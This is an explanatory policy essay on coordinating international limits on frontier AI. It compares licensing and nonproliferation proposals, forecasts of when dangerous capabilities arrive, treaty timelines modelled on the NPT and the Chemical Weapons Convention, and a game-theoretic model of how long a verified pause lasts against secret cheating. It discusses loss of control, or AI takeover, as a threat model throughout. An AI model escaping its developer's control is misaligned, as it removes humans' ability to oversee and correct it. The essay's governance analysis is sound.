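Authors who agreed on all these facts could still want different policies. Suppose everyone accepted that licensing open models would reduce the chance of a catastrophic attack next year from 2% to 1%, but would also prevent thousands of harmless researchers from publishing their work. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably accept that tradeoff, but Kapoor and Narayanan might not, especially if defenses could reduce the risk by a similar amount without restricting anyone.

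They would also worry about how the government later used its new powers. Governments built the nuclear inspection system around one technology, but other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI. Licensing could then give governments lasting power over what people may build, publish and study.

Scher and colleagues share some of this concern. They admit that authorities could abuse a system that monitors data centers and tracks researchers. But they think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company. They would limit the abuse with narrow powers, transparency and supervision by more than one country. These limits would help citizens of a democracy more than citizens of an authoritarian member state.

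The plans also differ in which states would hold power. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the leading role, and acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. Belfield would give control of frontier AI to the United States and its allies. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a balance in which no country can dominate, partly because a country that expected to lose everything might attack first. A government could not decide which of these outcomes to prefer just by measuring the capability lag more accurately.

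Hendrycks and colleagues favor a different policy from Scher and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about whether China and the United States could verify a halt more than about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues want an even stricter standard for losing control of AI, similar to that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

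### Disagreements about the danger itself

Some of the sharpest arguments are between people who, like Toner and MIRI's team, are discussing different dangers. Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation cause this confusion by talking about terrorists, because that sounds more respectable, when they worry at least as much about takeover as about misuse. As a result, they seem to be asking for permanent surveillance to stop attacks that better defenses might handle.

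Whether a lead helps also depends on the danger, since a lead over outsiders does not protect against an uncontrollable model that the leader itself is running. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if a careful company recognizes the danger of such a model and holds back, cheaper training will eventually allow a careless one to build something similar. The careful company's restraint helps only if researchers learn to control such models in the meantime or governments stop everyone else from building them.

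A coalition may include some members that joined because of misuse and others that fear a takeover. They could agree to track chips, test new models and delay dangerous releases, and this agreement might last until hospitals and power grids were well defended. The members that joined because of misuse would then have less reason to support the limits, while those that feared a takeover would still want them.

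## How does the best mix change with the timeline?

How much of any plan a coalition can finish depends on when a dangerous capability first appears and when outsiders obtain it. People often merge these two dates into a single "timeline". A forecast that AI will help novices make pathogens by January 2030 gives only the first date. Outsiders would then obtain the capability in May 2030 if the capability lag is four months, or in January 2034 if it is four years.

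A ceiling on training can delay the date when a dangerous capability first appears, while recruiting states and guarding models can delay the date when outsiders obtain it. Defenses reduce the harm once outsiders have the capability, but they don't delay either date. Suppose the capability appears in A months, outsiders obtain it L months later, and a defense takes R months to build. To have the defense ready when outsiders obtain the capability, the coalition has to start building within A + L − R months. If R is longer than L, the work has to begin before the first dangerous model exists.

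That deadline applies to misuse by outsiders. If the danger is loss of control, the first developer's own model could cause the disaster, so protection has to be ready L months sooner. Stopping only some of the uncontrolled projects also helps less. Suppose ten such projects each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 89%. Stopping five projects lowers it only to 67%, and stopping nine lowers it to 20%. If the ten projects instead led to separate, limited attacks, stopping five would halve the expected damage.

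Forecasts of the first date vary by decades. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published odds for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers than do without it. The group's model, using one member's inputs, gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That member lowered the odds to 60% and 80%. All these odds assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. The institute says similar panels underestimated progress on three earlier tests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median AGI forecast on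 the forecasting site Metaculus was 2033 in February. Another Metaculus median, of uncertain date, is November 2030. All these forecasts concern general ability or programming, and a specific dangerous capability can arrive much sooner, as hacking did in 2026.

### How long each response takes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long recruitment can take. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Ireland proposed the first UN resolution against spreading nuclear weapons in 1958. The United States submitted a draft treaty in August 1965, and two years later it and the Soviet Union introduced identical texts. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970 with 46 parties, rising to 91 by May 1975. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. Argentina and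 Algeria joined in 1995, according to the Dutch government's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

In a secret 1963 memorandum, the Pentagon judged that eight countries could probably make nuclear weapons within ten years, and that the cost would fall after that. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, but the Arms Control Association says Israel had secretly acquired the capability by about 1967.

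The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer. Talks made little progress until the 1980s, then sped up after a US draft in 1984 and the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Negotiators finished in September 1992. When the convention opened for signature the following January, 130 states signed within two days, according to ADST, an American diplomatic history organization. But it didn't take effect until 29 April 1997, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, because it needed 65 ratifications and then a further 180 days.

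An agreement that starts with the United States and China would need only two ratifications. The two years Washington and Moscow took to reach a common text are therefore a better guide than the chemical weapons talks to how long it would take.

Setting up inspections also takes time. According to Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the commission that prepared the chemical weapons inspections first met on 8 February 1993, more than four years before the permanent organization began work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think AI inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Most other methods need years of research. One of the more promising is a secure processor that checks what an AI chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test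 a version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

Voluntary testing by an existing agency can begin much sooner. According to Aspen Digital, CAISI was reportedly testing GPT-5.6 within weeks of President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on sharing models before release.

How fast a government can revise a threshold depends on the procedure. The technical body in MIRI's draft agreement could update thresholds as needed, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. In California, the first official review is due more than a year after the law passed, and the legislature would still have to act on it. Inspection powers can take longer to change than thresholds. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency took six years to adopt stronger inspection rules, which states could accept or decline.

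| Response | Precedent or estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict one hosted model | US order on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Hours |
| Begin voluntary testing | US tests of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Weeks |
| Fix a flaw that attackers already exploit | Median for flaws on a US government list | 43 days |
| Authorize a new vaccine | Covid-19 vaccine in Britain | Almost 11 months |
| Design and test secure processors for AI chips | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart | Under 2 years, plus installation |
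| Agree on a text between two rivals | US and Soviet drafts of the NPT, 1965–67 | 2 years |
| Prepare an inspection body | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993–97 | A little over 4 years |
| Take a treaty from first US draft to entry into force | NPT and Chemical Weapons Convention | 4.5 and about 13 years |
| Strengthen existing inspection powers | Nuclear inspections, 1991–97 | 6 years |

The table has no comparable precedent for protective equipment, because how soon it's available depends mostly on whether anyone bought it in advance. A hospital can hand out stored masks the same day but can't count on buying masks during a pandemic.

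### Three illustrative cases

The following cases are illustrations, not forecasts. "Several years" in the third case means four years. The last column shows how far the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls during the lag if efficiency triples each year.

| Case | First dangerous model | Outsiders match it | Fall in required compute during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 year from now | 1 year 4 months | 1.4-fold |
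| Middle | 5 years from now | 6 years 6 months | 5-fold |
| Long | 15 years from now | 19 years | 81-fold |

In each case, tests of the first dangerous model reveal the danger. A coalition that waits for those tests can respond only during the lag.

### Danger in one year, with a lag of four months

Hacking in 2026 was close to this case. In May, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, estimated that defenders had three to five months before AI-driven attacks became the norm, as R&D World reported. GLM-5.3, the open model that came close to Mythos at hacking, was available by the end of August.

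A coalition that waits for the first dangerous model before acting against misuse can still restrict access to that model, stop its own developers from publishing similar ones and fix some urgent flaws. But a vaccine started then would come seven months too late, even if it were developed at Covid speed. If work began today, regulators could authorize the vaccine in month 11, five months before outsiders had the model, although someone would have to guess the pathogen in advance and factories would still have to produce enough doses. Stockpiling masks, adding backup power and practicing how to restart a grid don't depend on such a guess, so the coalition should start with those.

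No treaty in the table fits into 16 months. Narrow recruitment can still help, such as getting one government to promise that its companies will not publish a particular kind of model. Restrictions like this only gain time for defenses. If the promise adds two months to the lag, defenders have six months instead of four. Lowering a compute threshold adds little, because the outsiders here have nearly as much effective compute as the leader and don't follow the coalition's rules.

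If the danger is loss of control, the coalition has 12 months, and masks and software patches will not contain a superintelligence. A halt by the leader alone would not help for long, because an outsider would match its model four months later. The United States and China would have to order their companies to stop the largest training runs and let inspectors watch the known data centers while engineers worked on better monitoring methods. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors' physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But the two governments would have to agree in half the time that the United States and the Soviet Union needed for a common NPT text, so this plan would probably fail unless an alarming event hurried them.

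### Danger in five years, with a lag of 18 months

A treaty becomes realistic here if governments start soon. At the NPT's pace, a treaty first drafted today would enter into force in month 55, five months before the first dangerous model.

Inspections could still be late. Suppose two governments take two years to agree on a text and only then spend a little over four years preparing an inspection body. Inspectors would be ready in about month 75, and outsiders would obtain the capability in month 78. The inspections would be barely in time to slow misuse, but 15 months too late to prevent the first developer from losing control. Governments should therefore fund the inspection body and its technology while they negotiate. If engineers started designing the secure processors now, they could finish in two years and have three more years to install them.

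Defenses against misuse can start later than in the first case. Eighteen months would be enough time to authorize a vaccine at Covid speed and produce it for another seven months, and for most well-staffed organizations to install ordinary patches. Work on equipment that stays in service for decades still has to start before the danger is visible. Delaying the release of open models gives more time to finish any remaining defenses.

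Thresholds matter more than in the short case. A ceiling just below the training compute of the first dangerous model would have to fall about fivefold before the lag ended. If the treaty's limits could change only at a conference every few years, the whole lag could pass between conferences, so the coalition would need a technical body with standing authority to lower the ceiling, as MIRI proposes.

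For loss of control, the coalition also has to decide which states must be members by month 60 and which can join during the following 18 months. At the NPT's average pace between 1970 and 1975, only about 13 states would join then, so the founding members should hold nearly all the large clusters. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Such controls help most if they come early, before many other countries have large stocks.

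### Danger in fifteen years, with a lag of four years

Even a treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention could be in force before the first dangerous model appears. The coalition could build an inspection body, discover its weaknesses and spend another six years correcting them, as the nuclear inspectors did after Iraq.

When the danger is 15 years away, the coalition should first agree on who sets training limits, what evidence they use and how inspectors check compliance, and choose a numerical limit later. If efficiency tripled every year, training the same capability in 15 years would take about 14 million times less compute than today. A full halt now would also deprive the public of 15 years of benefits before the danger appeared.

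A hospital or power company could protect itself against misuse by buying more secure equipment as the old equipment wore out, which costs far less than replacing everything in a hurry. Vaccine factories, disease monitoring and secure computers could be ready before outsiders obtained the capability, and four years would leave time to develop defenses against the specific threat. Release controls would allow more time to finish any remaining defenses. But their threshold would have to fall 81-fold during the lag to keep up with the danger, and by then it would cover many harmless developers. The coalition should plan to relax these controls as the defenses come into use.

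Loss of control is harder to prevent even on this schedule, because one powerful holdout could be enough to cause it. China and France joined the NPT 27 years after the first US draft, eight years longer than the coalition has in this case, though France had promised to act as if it belonged. The coalition should therefore start recruiting the states that hold chips long before anyone needs to agree on an exact limit. MIRI's proposed sequence of transparency first and binding limits later suits this case.

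### How long a pause can last

Even an agreement that starts in time may not last as long as the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. That learning slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that has stopped.

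Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so although the visible gap between their models stays the same, the follower can close it faster as time passes. If the follower starts a secret program when the pause begins, the leader has 12 months to discover it and respond. The leader has 8.6 months if the program starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes the race. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the response time shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to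 month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

These durations are far too short for the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, in which the two countries stop in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan finds that the date depends most on monitoring costs and on how fast compute grows. A long pause therefore needs limits on both training and new chips, and inspections that get cheaper over time.

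The exact numbers deserve little confidence because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the same simulation a follower that cheats from the start still reaches the final capability level after the leader. When Gan uses the scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating.

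A 32% chance of detection also leaves a secret program with a 68% chance of success. Those odds may be enough to deter a government that weighs gains against losses, but they are not acceptable if one uncontrolled project could be fatal. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause takes about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

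### Which step comes first?

A coalition that wants to limit frontier training should recruit its strongest rival before lowering the limits on its own developers. Otherwise its developers slow down while the rival catches up. In Gan's simulation, an unrestricted race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If only the leader slows down to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling, the global chance rises to 97%, because most of the delay comes late and lets a less careful follower catch up at a dangerous stage. If both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the chance falls to 27%. These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions, but the argument for recruiting the rival first applies whenever the rival is close enough to take advantage of the leader's restraint.

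An agreement is harder to reach if the leader waits for its rival to catch up. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, such rivals cannot reach an agreement at the normal monitoring cost, but one could start at half that cost. Work on cheaper verification should therefore begin before negotiations, even if neither government is ready to accept a limit.

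States with few chips present the opposite problem, because they give up more by joining as the limit falls. It makes sense to invite them early and write the future reductions into the founding agreement. If recruitment took two years and training efficiency tripled each year, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level to keep blocking the same capability. New members should know this before they sign, or they may feel that the coalition changed the terms afterwards. Strict rules may still discourage them from joining, but a limit loose enough to attract every state would not control the danger.

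When the risk is misuse, the coalition should delay a model's release only if it has a plan to use the delay for defense. Without a plan, the delay postpones some attacks but leaves defenders no better prepared when an outsider publishes an equivalent model. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had not announced such a plan. It announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating reports of software flaws, only in July, two weeks after lifting the restriction. According to Aspen Digital, there was little public information about how Gold Eagle would prioritize patches or help organizations without the staff to install them.

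Defenders can also waste a delay by rushing. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, warned that companies trying to install patches within two hours may skip testing whether an update breaks something else, and end up with worse flaws. He recommended dividing networks so that an attacker who breaks into one part can't reach the rest, according to R&D World. Dividing networks is a better use of a short delay than trying to fix every flaw, because it also limits attacks through flaws nobody has found.

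If the danger is loss of control, the developer would also have to stop running the model, or contain it securely, and use the time for safety research. Gan estimates that if both countries did equal, verified amounts of this research, their agreement could last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because a safer outcome would make both more willing to keep paying for inspections.
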